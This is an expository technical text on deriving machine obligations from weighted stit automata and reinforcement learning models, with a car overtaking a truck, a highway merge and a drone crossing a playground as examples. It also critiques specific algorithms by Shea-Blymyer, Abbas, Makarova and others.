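| State | Action | Next state | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | stay | Behind | 4 |
| Behind | pull out | Oncoming lane | 1 |
| Oncoming lane | get back | Behind | 2 |
| Oncoming lane | stay out | Crash | 0 |
| Crash | (no choice) | Crash | 0 |

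Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give three examples of accumulation functions:

- The minimum is the lowest weight on the history. If the weights are times to collision, the value of a history is its closest call.
- The discounted sum is w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later weights count for less.
- The long-run average is the average weight per step as the number of steps grows without limit.

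A plain sum of the weights would not work because, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note, if all the weights are positive, every history has infinite value and every future is ideal.

The choice of function affects whether a single manoeuvre lowers the value of a history. Suppose the car pulls out once, pulls back in and then stays behind the truck forever. With the minimum, this history is worth 1, while never pulling out is worth 4. With a discounted sum and γ = ½, the values are 4 and 8 respectively. With the long-run average, both histories are worth 4, because the average ignores anything that happens only a finite number of times. If a designer uses the average, a penalty for running a single red light has no effect, however large it is, unless running the light changes what happens in the long run.

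The minimum has a different drawback, which is that a single close call can cancel the duty to keep a larger margin. Suppose the weights are times to collision and the car has already come within one second of a crash. No history through the present moment can now have a value above 1, so keeping a five-second margin from now on is no better than keeping a one-second margin. The algorithm would not account for the close call, because it starts a new tree at whichever state it is checking. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that with a discounted sum or a long-run average, it makes no difference where the tree starts.

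### The algorithm step by step

To find out whether α ought to see to it that A in a given state, the 2021 algorithm goes through four steps:

1. For each action available in that state, build an automaton whose executions are exactly those that begin with this action.
2. Compute the best value u and the worst value ℓ of these executions.
3. Discard an action if its best value is lower than the worst value of some other action.
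4. Check that each remaining action guarantees A. If they all do, α has the duty.

In the first step, the algorithm isolates "stay" by deleting the "pull out" transition from the table. It also adds a complete copy of the original automaton and redirects every transition that returns to the initial state into this copy, so that all the car's options are available again after its first choice. Without the copy, the car would have to stay behind the truck forever, although it is choosing only its first action.

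The program's method for the second step depends on the accumulation function. For the minimum, it only has to examine executions that go to a simple loop and then repeat it forever, and there are finitely many of these. A shortcut that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave in 2020 is wrong. It takes the best value to be the highest weight of any transition the automaton can reach, but a car that pulls out can later reach a transition with weight 4 even though its minimum can't exceed 1.

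For a discounted sum, the program treats the automaton as a special case of a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with random outcomes. It finds the best value by value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the best value obtainable from each state. To find the worst value, the program negates every weight, finds the best value again and negates the result.

The second and third steps give these results for the car behind the truck:

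| Accumulation function | Stay | Pull out | Actions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | both |
| Discounted sum, γ = ½ | 4.5 to 8 | 1 to 4 | stay |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 4.9 to 40 | 1 to 35.2 | both |
| Long-run average | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | both |

With γ = ½, the worst result of staying is that the car stays for one step, then pulls out and crashes. This is worth 4 + ½ × 1 = 4.5, which is more than the best result of pulling out, so "stay" is the only optimal action. Staying guarantees that the car is behind the truck at the next moment, so the car has a duty to see to this.

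The car has no duty to guarantee that it never crashes, because it can stay now and still pull out and crash later. If the algorithm had deleted "pull out", it would have wrongly reported this duty.

When γ is 0.9, the car no longer has a duty to stay. The later weights count for more, and they depend on choices the car has not yet made. DAU treats those choices as open, so the ranges become wide and overlap. Here the far-sighted car has less strict duties than the short-sighted one, which may surprise a designer.

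In the fourth step, the program passes ordinary temporal formulas to an existing model checker. If A has the form [α dstit: φ], the program must also check that φ was not already inevitable in the original automaton. It can handle ¬[α dstit: φ] in a similar way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say they could extend the algorithm to formulas with more nested operators.

They give the running time as

O(2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|)).

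Here σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| is the number of states and transitions, c is the time needed to compute the best and worst values, and |φ| is the length of the temporal formula. The running time can double with every symbol added to the formula, but traffic rules are usually short. The size of the automaton is a bigger concern because, to model several cars, an engineer combines their automata into one, with a state for every combination of the individual states. Ten cars with eight states each produce more than a billion combinations.

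### Checking conditional duties

The method suggested in the 2020 paper for checking a duty with a condition B keeps only the optimal actions that guarantee B. This fails for the cyclist beside the parked van. Given that α does not wait, it ought to pass. But without the condition, the only optimal action is to wait, which violates the condition, so no action is left to check.

The 2021 version instead looks for executions on which B is true. B must be a condition that is settled within a fixed number of steps, τ, such as "β yields within three steps" but not "β never brakes". For each action, the program generates every opening sequence of τ steps that makes B true, computes the best and worst values of what can follow, and combines the results into one range for the action. The number of opening sequences can grow as σ^τ. With three transitions out of every state (σ = 3), there are up to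 81 sequences of four steps and up to almost 3.5 billion of twenty steps.

When the preprint's pseudocode combines the results, it wrongly takes the highest of the worst values as an action's worst value, where it should take the lowest. It correctly takes the highest of the best values as the best value. Suppose an action K has two opening sequences, one worth between 0 and 2 and the other between 6 and 8, while another action is always worth 5. The range for K should be 0 to 8, so α has no duty to choose K. The printed rule gives 6 to 8, which eliminates the other action, so α appears to have a duty to choose K even though K could lead to a value of 0. This is probably a misprint, but anyone implementing the pseudocode should correct it.

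### Where the algorithm and the definition disagree

A more serious problem affects the unconditional algorithm too. The algorithm computes a single range for each action, whereas DAU compares two actions separately for each combination of the other agents' choices.

Suppose α can keep a long or a short gap behind another car, β, while β either drives smoothly or brakes hard at the same time. A long gap is worth 5 if β drives smoothly and 2 if it brakes hard, and a short gap is worth 4 and 1 in the same two cases. Keeping a long gap is better whatever β does, so it dominates, and α ought to do it. But the algorithm compares the range 2 to 5 with the range 1 to 4. Because these overlap, it counts both actions as optimal and reports no obligation.

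The ranges in the parked van example show when this matters.

| Situation | Wait | Pass | Duty by definition | Duty according to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road ahead | 4 to 5 | 0 to 8 | none | none |
| Red light ahead | 4 to 5 | 0 to 5 | not to pass | none |
| Cyclist beside the van | 4 to 5 | 0 to 3 | not to pass | not to pass |

The mistake appears in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 proof. They wrote that, by the definition of dominance, one action is at least as good as another exactly when its worst value is at least as high as the other's best value. This is true only if there is a single background state, meaning that no other agent is choosing at the same moment.

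They also say that the algorithm works for automata that represent several agents. It does, but it then computes what the whole group ought to do, because each action of the combined automaton is a joint action of all the agents. Since nobody outside the group is choosing, there is only one background state, and comparing ranges is legitimate. If an engineer wants to know what α alone ought to do and labels the transitions with only α's actions, the algorithm treats β's choices as chance events.

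Even with one background state, the algorithm and the definition can disagree about ties. Under the definition, an action that is always worth 5 dominates one worth either 5 or 0. The algorithm doesn't discard the second action, because its best value is not below 5. Ties like this are common when the value of a history is the minimum of a few whole-number weights.

These errors can make the algorithm keep actions that are not optimal, but never discard an optimal one. It discards an action only if every result of some other action is worth more than every one of its own results, and in that case the other action is also better in each background state. Any duty the algorithm reports is therefore one that α has, but α may also have duties that the algorithm misses.

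The opposite holds for weak permissions, because whenever the algorithm misses a duty, it wrongly reports that α is permitted to do the contrary. In the gap example, it would report that the car is permitted to keep a short gap.

The fix is to compute a separate range for each of α's actions in each background state, then compare the actions state by state, as the definition requires. This takes more computation, since five other cars with three options each already create 243 background states.

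### A highway controller

In 2004, Alain Girault published a controller that lets a car join an automated highway, cruise and leave. If every car uses this controller, there are no collisions, and each car either merges and exits or safely abandons the attempt. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modeled the controller as a stit automaton and assigned a weight to each transition. They assumed that other cars might not have the controller and might drive recklessly, so α can reach the collision state from every state except the one in which it has decided not to enter the highway.

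They first checked three missions, which are ordinary temporal formulas without any "ought":

- ∃◇(on highway): the car can get onto the highway.
- ∃◇≤4(reach exit): the car can reach the exit lane within four steps.
- ∃□¬collision: there is a future in which the car never collides.

The automaton satisfies all three, but they are easy to meet. The third would be true even for a car that crashed on every history but one.

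They then checked whether the car ought to ensure that it never collides. It has this duty only in the state in which it stays off the highway. In the other states, α cannot guarantee the result alone, as with the rule against rear-end collisions.

α has no duty to ensure that there is never a collision, even on the condition that there never is one. A conditional ought requires an action that guarantees the outcome even on histories where the condition is false, and α has no such action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group. Their algorithm doesn't strictly cover this case, because no fixed number of steps can settle whether the car will ever collide, but the definition gives the same answer.

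They also report that α has no obligation to avoid a collision at the next moment, saying that every available action could lead to one. This explanation conflicts with their own definition of a stit automaton, in which two actions available in a state cannot lead to the same next state. If there is only one collision state, at most one of α's actions can lead straight to it. They call that action "collide" in their diagram, as if α chose to crash, and every other action would guarantee no collision at the next moment. An engineer who wants to represent crashes caused by other drivers needs a separate collision state for each of α's actions.

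Next they imagined that the car was an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. They checked whether it is permitted to reach the exit within four steps, and found that it is. But this is only a weak permission, and in this automaton the car has it whenever it can reach the exit in time, so we learn no more from this check than from the second mission.

The last check concerned the permission to drive assertively, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had taken from RSS. Let D, for defensive driving, stand for the earlier formula g_α R ¬p_α, which describes waiting for the right-of-way. They distinguished two permissions:

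- The assertive permission is P[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: D]]. α may refrain from ensuring that it drives defensively.
- The aggressive permission is P[α cstit: [α dstit: ¬D]]. α may ensure that it does not drive defensively.

When the car passes the entry, it has the assertive permission but not the aggressive one. Neither result is informative, because D is true on every execution from that point, so α can neither see to D in the dstit sense nor prevent it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that the assertive permission would hold whatever the weights were.

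### Changing the weights

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modified the automaton to show the effect of the weights. α can now merge civilly, after which it always yields to other traffic, or uncivilly, after which it may or may not yield. They also added a second car, β, which normally avoids collisions. A crash happens only if α does not yield and β drives aggressively.

α could now avoid every collision by always yielding. But at the start, it still has no duty to ensure that it never collides, because at least one optimal first action leaves open a later refusal to yield. The duty to avoid a collision at the next moment does arise at the point where α has to decide whether to yield. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas produced it by giving yielding a high weight, which makes it the only optimal action there. They then tried a second set of weights, under which not yielding is optimal too.

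| Duty or permission at the entry | Original automaton | Modified, yielding preferred | Modified, second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision next | no | yes | no |
| Assertive permission | yes, trivially | no | yes |
| Aggressive permission | no | no | yes |

A designer could not have given α the duty by lowering the value of a crash. That change lowers only the worst result of not yielding, and the algorithm discards that action only if its best result is too low. For α to have the duty, yielding has to be worth more than not yielding even when β behaves well.

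The table also shows that α gains or loses both permissions together once it has a real choice. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced the two permissions to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. But if α can only yield or not yield, one option guarantees defensive driving and the other rules it out, so under any set of weights, α is permitted to drive assertively only if it is also permitted to drive aggressively. To separate the two, the automaton would need a third option, such as edging forward and waiting to see whether β makes room.

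In the modified automaton, the ambulance can also lose its permission to leave early. After a civil merge, the weights favour civil cruising, which keeps the ambulance on the highway for at least one more step. If that is the only optimal action, the ambulance is not permitted to go straight to the exit, even though it could. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position, because insisting on defensive driving rules out an early exit that might be necessary. A designer could assign different values to histories with an emergency on board, but the automaton would then have to represent whether there is one.

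The study shows that a program can derive duties from a weighted automaton and that changing the weights changes the duties in ways a designer might not foresee. It is weak evidence about real controllers. The automaton is small and hand-built, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the second set of weights to remove the duty and create the aggressive permission. They also don't show that Girault's controller chooses its actions by these weights. If it doesn't, the program could correctly derive a duty to yield even if the car never yields.

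### Later tools

In a survey written in September 2021, Shea-Blymyer called for more model checking with deontic logic and more practical applications. He and Abbas had already proposed a program that would adjust the weights until a system had the obligations its designer wanted.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later moved from hand-built automata to agents that maximise expected value. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) introduces Expected Act Utilitarianism, the probabilistic variant of DAU. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents one algorithm that checks whether a learning agent has the right strategic obligations and another that modifies its policy to meet them.

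This newer approach doesn't require anyone to invent weights just for the check. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* translates the agent's own decision problem into a stit model, so that an action is optimal in the model exactly when it is optimal for the agent, given its rewards. The tests of the 2024 algorithms are still modest, covering toy gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid, and finite models that approximate the policies of neural networks.

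## Obligations under probability and in learned policies

On the clear road, waiting behind the parked van is worth 5 if β yields and 4 if β drives on, while passing is worth 8 if β yields and 0 if it drives on. DAU gives α no duty to wait and no duty to pass, however likely β is to yield. But if β yields with probability p, the expected value of waiting is 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p, and that of passing is 8p. Passing is better if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent, and waiting is better below that.

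Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), the probabilistic variant of DAU, bases obligations on this comparison. An action is optimal in EAU if no available action has a higher expected value, and α ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A. So α ought to pass if p > 4/7 and to wait if p < 4/7.

### What expected value changes

In EAU, unlike DAU, the size of the loss matters. If a collision had a value of minus a million, passing would be better only if the probability of β failing to yield were below about three in a million. McNamara also has a duty to keep his appointment again, because the risk on the way is small.

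EAU also gives α a reason to signal before joining a busy road. Signalling is worth 7 if β makes room and 3 if it doesn't, and not signalling is worth 8 or 4 in the same two cases. Suppose β makes room 90 percent of the time after a signal and 30 percent of the time without one. The expected value is then 6.6 for signalling and 5.2 for not signalling, so under EAU α ought to signal, whereas DAU does not settle whether it should.

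However, the duties are only as reliable as the probabilities. If an engineer estimates p at 0.6 when it is really 0.5, the model gives α a duty to pass, although waiting is worth 4.5 and passing only 4. Such a model also no longer treats β as an agent. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Alena Makarova and Houssam Abbas, treats all other agents as part of an uncertain environment, so the model contains no duties for them.

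Some of the resulting duties sound strange. If p is 0.6, passing is optimal and brings a 40 percent chance of a collision, so α ought to see to it that a collision has a 40 percent chance of happening. This is a side effect of closure under consequence, as was the overtaking car's duty to limit its motor's energy consumption.

### Guaranteeing a probability

That last duty concerns a probability, not an outcome. To express such duties, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe states of affairs in EAU with Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), a temporal logic for systems with random behaviour. Its main operator sets a bound on a probability. We can write it as Pr, since P already stands for permission:

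- Pr≥0.9(◇g) means that g eventually holds with probability at least 0.9.
- Pr<0.01(◇g) means that g eventually holds with probability below 0.01.

A PCTL formula can appear inside both [α cstit: …] and ⊗[α cstit: …], which removes one of the main drawbacks of cstit. A car that may meet black ice can't guarantee that it stops at the junction. But if braking works 9,999 times out of 10,000, the car can guarantee that it stops with probability at least 0.999, written Pr≥0.999(◇stopped). It can therefore see to it that this formula holds, and can have a duty to do so.

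### A tree with two decisions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a small tree. Its labels suggest a gambling story, in which an agent can bet on a coin now (K₂) or put off the decision (K₁) until a later moment m′, when it can abstain (K₃) or bet on a different coin (K₄).

| Choice at m | Choice at m′ | History | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K₁, put off | K₃, abstain | h₁ | 1 | 7 |
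| K₁, put off | K₄, bet | h₂, heads | 0.7 | 8 |
| K₁, put off | K₄, bet | h₃, tails | 0.3 | 4 |
| K₂, bet now | none | h₄, heads | 0.5 | 10 |
| K₂, bet now | none | h₅, tails | 0.5 | 5 |

We evaluate the tree from the end backwards. The quality of an action, Q(K), is the average quality of the best action at each moment K can lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching that moment:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) · max Q(K′),

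where the sum runs over the next moments m′ and the maximum over the actions K′ available there. At m′, betting is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, so abstaining, at 7, is better. Putting off the decision is therefore worth 7. Betting now is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which makes it the only optimal action at m, so the agent ought to bet. At m′ it ought to abstain. In DAU it would have neither duty, because no action dominates another at either moment.

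Because its formula takes a maximum, EAU ranks actions by assuming that the agent will choose well later, whereas DAU treats the agent's later choices as open. In the case of the sick relative, if a visit is worth 10 on either day, EAU also values putting it off at 10, so the agent has no duty to go today. EAU also gives Professor Procrastinate a duty to accept the book review, which carries the same danger as Horty's strategic ought if he then fails to write it.

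### Obligations of a whole policy

Under EAU, this assumption applies only to ranking actions. What an action guarantees still depends on every history it leaves open. If h₁ were worth 10, putting off the decision (K₁) would be optimal, and the agent would do best to abstain afterwards. But the agent would have no duty at m to see to it that it abstains, because K₁ also leaves open the histories on which it bets.

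Shea-Blymyer and Abbas removed this mismatch in 2024 by adding a strategic ought, ⊗[α s-stit: A]. A strategy is optimal if it picks an optimal action at every moment. α strategically ought to see to it that A if A holds on every history that can occur under any optimal strategy. If h₁ is worth 10, the only optimal strategy is to put off the decision and then abstain, so the agent strategically ought to abstain. With the original values, the agent ought to bet now in both senses.

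The strategic ought suits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It learns a policy that fixes its choice in every state, and engineers normally let it follow that policy for as long as it runs.

### From rewards to duties

The usual model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward. The utility of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

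An MDP can be translated into a stit model much as a stit automaton can, with the value of each history being its discounted sum of rewards. Because every visit to a state becomes a new moment, a command such as "go north" becomes a different stit action each time. Makarova and Abbas therefore think it is better to translate MDPs into stit models with action types, which group such actions together.

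Under this translation, Q(K) corresponds to the expected utility of taking an action and acting optimally from then on, which reinforcement learning programs already estimate. Optimal actions match in the two models, and optimal strategies match optimal policies. An agent therefore has a strategic obligation if the policy with the highest utility would fulfil it. An agent that has learned a worse policy still has the obligation but may not fulfil it.

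### Testing a policy for an obligation

This correspondence gives Shea-Blymyer and Abbas a short procedure for checking a strategic obligation:

1. Find the optimal policy by value iteration.
2. Delete every transition that belongs to an action the policy does not choose. What remains is a Markov chain, a system with random events but no choices.
3. Use the model checker Storm to test whether the PCTL formula is true in the chain.

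The procedure assumes a single optimal policy. If several are tied, it picks one by a fixed rule, so it can report a duty that the agent doesn't have. On the clear road with p exactly 4/7, waiting and passing are equally good. If the rule picked waiting, the procedure would report that α has a duty not to pass, though by the definition α has no duty either way. The algorithm for DAU, by contrast, missed duties but never reported false ones.

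Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say they could modify the procedure to check all optimal policies. For a formula that sets a minimum probability, it would be enough to keep every optimal action in step 2 and test the lowest probability that the remaining choices allow.

They timed the procedure on a model of a cart that balances a pole by moving along a track. The real system has continuous positions and angles, so they used a finite approximation built from recorded runs of a random policy, with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and more than three million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the probability that the pole's angle or the cart's position falls in a particular fifth of its range. For the seven formulas whose times they list, checking the obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor.

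Checking whether the agent had any strategy that guaranteed a formula took about twice as long as checking an obligation, because only the obligation check reduces the model to a chain, which here had fewer than 200,000 transitions. Both checks used the finite approximation, so an obligation found there applies to the real cart only as far as the approximation is accurate. Still, this model is far larger than the hand-built highway automaton.

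### The drone and the playground

The same 2024 paper also changes policies that break an obligation. Its main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a small grid city to a hospital in high wind. The drone can move in four directions. A move succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the wind pushes the drone in each of the other three directions 10 percent of the time. The hospital gives a reward of 10 and every other square gives a reward of −1, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground.

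The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75:

⊗[α s-stit: Pr≥0.75(□¬playground)].

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can't require the drone to avoid the playground with certainty, because the wind may always blow it off course, and no policy avoids the playground with a probability above 0.998. By EAU's definition, the drone doesn't have the obligation to avoid the playground, since its optimal policy almost always crosses it. They instead treat the obligation as a design requirement, leaving the rewards unchanged and looking for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while satisfying the formula inside the obligation.

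Existing methods for constrained MDPs maximise reward while limiting some expected cost. They normally discount the cost, so a late breach counts for less than an early one. PCTL does not discount, so a visit to the playground counts equally whenever it happens.

The drone's policy consists of 64 numbers, the probabilities of each of the four moves in each of 16 squares. For any policy, a program can calculate two gradients. One shows how to change these numbers to raise the probability of avoiding the playground, and the other shows how to change them to raise utility. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways of finding a compromise:

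- Line search mixes the most cautious policy with the most rewarding one in 100 steps, shifting the weights by one percentage point each time.
- The average-gradient method moves the policy in the average direction of the two gradients.
- The alternating-gradient method follows the first gradient while the probability is below 0.75 and the second while it is above.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Utility |
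|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search, best policy that complies | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | near 1 | just below 110 |
| Alternating gradient | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

Line search found no compliant policy better than the cautious one. As the mix shifted from the cautious policy toward the rewarding one, utility fell at first, and by the time it recovered, the probability was too low to comply. Utility probably fell because a drone that mixes two routes move by move wanders between them without getting the benefits of either.

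The alternating method did best, but its probability kept oscillating around 0.75, so a designer has to stop the program at a policy above the threshold. The method's advantage also depends on the settings. Over a range of learning rates, and with at least 16 of the 64 derivatives in each update, every policy it found met the threshold, but utility varied from about 107, which is no better than averaging, to about 119.

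In *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024) report that each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to compute and that the drone's policy settled after roughly 300 updates, or 90 seconds. They suggest that a machine could adapt to new obligations while running if these change rarely, but add that a proper assessment needs more experiments. The drone's city has fewer than twenty usable squares, so the 90 seconds is weak evidence of how long a car would take.

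### An obligation that permits too much

In a further test, the drone may cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the content of this obligation as

Pr≥0.75(◇playground) → Pr≥0.9(◇checkpoint).

They read it as "avoid the playground or visit the checkpoint", find a policy for each option, and keep the better one. Avoiding the playground is worth almost 120 and visiting the checkpoint less than 40, so the drone avoids the playground.

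The formula is much weaker than this reading because it connects two probabilities, not two events on the same flight. A drone that crosses the playground on 74 percent of its flights and never visits the checkpoint makes the first part false, and so satisfies the whole formula. The designers should instead require a high probability that the drone does not enter the playground before visiting the checkpoint.

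The checkpoint policy has low utility for a separate reason, which is that it depends only on the square the drone is in, so the drone cannot behave differently after it has passed inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that if it could, it would take the short route after the inspection, and visiting the checkpoint would be the better option. An engineer can make this possible by including in each state whether the drone has already been inspected.

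### Learning behind a shield

The drone's designers knew the rewards in advance, but a learning agent usually has to discover them by exploring, and it may break its obligation while doing so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a shield, which blocks any action that would violate the content of the obligation.

The experiment used 24 randomly generated grids of 12 by 12 squares. Each had ten blocked squares, ten pits with a penalty of 10 that ended the run, ten coins worth 5 and a goal worth 10. The agent had to avoid the coins with a probability above 0.75, an obligation chosen because it conflicts with the rewards. It started with a random policy and arbitrary guesses about the rewards, and it updated both after every run of up to 100 steps.

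When the agent pursued only utility with the shield in place, it took no forbidden actions. Without the shield, its final policy would have avoided the coins less than 20 percent of the time on average, because the shield had always blocked the forbidden actions and the agent had never learned to avoid them itself.

With the alternating method behind the same shield, the average probability rose over 500 runs but levelled out below 0.70. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that engineers could remove the shield from a policy trained this way to save computing time. The result as it stands does not support this suggestion, because the average policy still fell short of 0.75. The experiment shows that an engineer has to test a learned policy without its shield before relying on the policy alone.

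### Bad luck and breach

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also checked an obligation that applies after something has gone wrong. They put a high reward on the checkpoint, which gives the drone a duty to reach it with probability at least 0.7. If the drone moves north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They checked this by forcing the drone north and running their procedure from the square where it ended up. As with the overtaking car, both duties follow from the same values.

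They describe the move north as a violation of the first duty, but that depends on why the drone moved north. The duty is to secure a probability of 0.7. A drone that heads for the checkpoint has done so even if the wind then carries it north, so only a drone that chose to fly north has broken the duty. The difference does not matter for deciding what to do next, and the check covers both cases. To assign blame, however, an investigator would need to tell the two cases apart, which requires a record of the drone's commands as well as its positions.

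### Improving a policy one state at a time

In 2025, Makarova and Abbas published a different method, which adapts policy improvement, a standard technique that starts with a policy and changes its action in one state at a time. They consider only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, whereas the drone's policies could choose at random.

The method handles formulas of the form Pr≥λ(Φ U Ψ), where λ is the required probability and Φ U Ψ, "Φ until Ψ", means that Ψ eventually holds and Φ holds at every moment before that. For example, a robot may have to reach its goal with probability at least 0.85 without first entering a hazard. The algorithm works as follows:

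1. Find the highest probability of Φ U Ψ that any policy achieves, and start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. Calculate the utility of each state under the current policy.
3. For each state s, calculate x_s, the probability of satisfying Φ U Ψ from there under the current policy.
4. For each action a available in s, calculate the probability of satisfying Φ U Ψ if the agent takes a and then returns to the current policy. This is the average of x over the possible next states.
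5. Keep only the actions for which this probability is at least λ. If no policy can satisfy Φ U Ψ from s, keep them all.
6. Among these, choose the action with the highest expected utility, and switch to it if it improves the policy.
7. Repeat for all states until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, meaning that no change in a single state would raise utility without violating the formula. They show that every change keeps the policy compliant, no change lowers its utility, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end.

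The first step of the proof has a gap because the formula must be true at the initial state, but step 5 of the algorithm tests the probability from s. Suppose the threshold λ is 0.5. Wind forces a drone down just after take-off on 40 percent of flights, and on the rest it reaches a junction. From there, the safe route succeeds with probability 0.9 and a more rewarding one with probability 0.5. With the safe route, the probability of success from the start is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the policy complies. At the junction, the algorithm switches to the more rewarding route because 0.5 is not below λ. The probability of success from the start is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the policy no longer complies.

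The test can also be too strict, because a policy may fail to reach the target from some rarely visited state and still reach it often enough from the initial state. The program can fix both faults by recalculating the probability from the initial state for every proposed change and rejecting the change if the result is below λ. With this correction, the rest of the proof works.

### How far the method gets

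Makarova and Abbas tried the algorithm on two tiny MDPs, small enough to find the true optimum by trying every policy.

| MDP and requirement | Result without exploration | True optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four states, reach the target with probability 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states, reach the target and avoid another state first, 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six states, reach the target with probability 0.3 | 26.03 | 78.71 |
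| Six states, reach the goal without entering a hazard, 0.85 | a local optimum | 168.42 |

In the first case, the required probability of reaching the target was 0.4, and the starting policy reached it with probability 0.44. The final policy reached it with probability 1, because the more rewarding route happened to be more reliable.

In the third case, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a third of the maximum possible utility. Its starting policy differed from an optimal one in a single state, but the algorithm changed the action in another state and never reached an optimal policy. The test in step 5 may have caused this. Under the optimal policy, the robot has no chance of reaching the target from the state in question, although its chance from the start is 0.5, above the required 0.3.

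To escape such traps, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm explore. With probability ε, it picks a random action from those that pass the test, even if this lowers utility. In the fourth case, one run's utility fell from 149.71 to 149.53, then rose to the optimum of 168.42. They ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several values of ε. For the fourth requirement, the best value was 0.4, and even then only 42 of the 100 runs found the optimum. With more exploration, the policy often failed to settle. In theory, an algorithm that explores forever will eventually visit the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas admit that this is little more than brute force.

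A local optimum can therefore be a poor policy, even on a problem with six states. However, the method always puts the required probability before reward. The paper leaves open how to guarantee a global optimum and how to handle agents that can't fully observe their state, as is normal for a car.

### Norms in larger environments

Both methods need the probability of every transition. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle very large numbers of states, usually works without these probabilities. In the closest recent work in that field, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) describe each norm violation by a temporal formula and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the formula comes true. They do not use EAU.

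In one experiment, agents learned to play Pac-Man, where eating ghosts earns points, under norms such as "do not eat ghosts". With this norm, they ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game on average, compared with about 3.7 without norms, but their average score fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869. This means that at most one game in a hundred contained a violation. Judging by the 10,000 test games per policy, the agents would therefore have met a probabilistic duty with a threshold of 0.99.

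Neufeld and colleagues also tested conflicting norms. One agent had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, was forbidden to eat ghosts, and had to give up a turn after eating one. With the better of two learning methods, it missed the deadline in about 3 percent of games, ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and almost always gave up a turn afterwards. This is close to the best possible result under those norms. But penalties do not guarantee compliance, and the researchers had to find suitable ones by trial and error, running 100 trials for each set of norms.

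Other recent methods act on the agent's choices more directly. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use expert demonstrations to learn which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states, then force the agent to take the obligatory ones. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) infers moral obligations from reasons and trains neural networks to choose actions that fulfil them.

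### Choosing the threshold

A probabilistic duty depends heavily on its threshold, which logic can't supply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk the people affected will accept. Makarova and Abbas add that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates and a wider safety case. The 0.75 threshold in the drone example has no such basis, and it would let the drone carry biohazardous material over a playground on one flight in four.

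The highest possible threshold is not always right either. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly before everything else. Because any trip carries some risk of collision, the car never drives. It can drive if the threshold is set slightly below certainty.

The right threshold also depends on how often the machine acts. If a drone avoids the playground on each flight with probability 0.75, independently of its other flights, it has about a 6 percent chance of avoiding it on all of ten flights. Even at 0.998, a drone that flew once a day for a year would be slightly more likely than not to cross the playground at least once. A designer who cares about the total number of crossings should choose an acceptable number per year and calculate the threshold for each flight from that.

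A car can meet a probability threshold for each duty separately without meeting it for all of them together. If it obeys each of two rules with probability 0.9, it may obey both with a probability of only 0.8. With ten such rules, there may be no trip on which it obeys them all, because it could break a different rule in each tenth of its trips. DAU's principle that obligations combine still applies, but it combines the ten statements about probability. A designer who wants the car to obey every rule on most trips has to set the threshold for obeying all the rules together.

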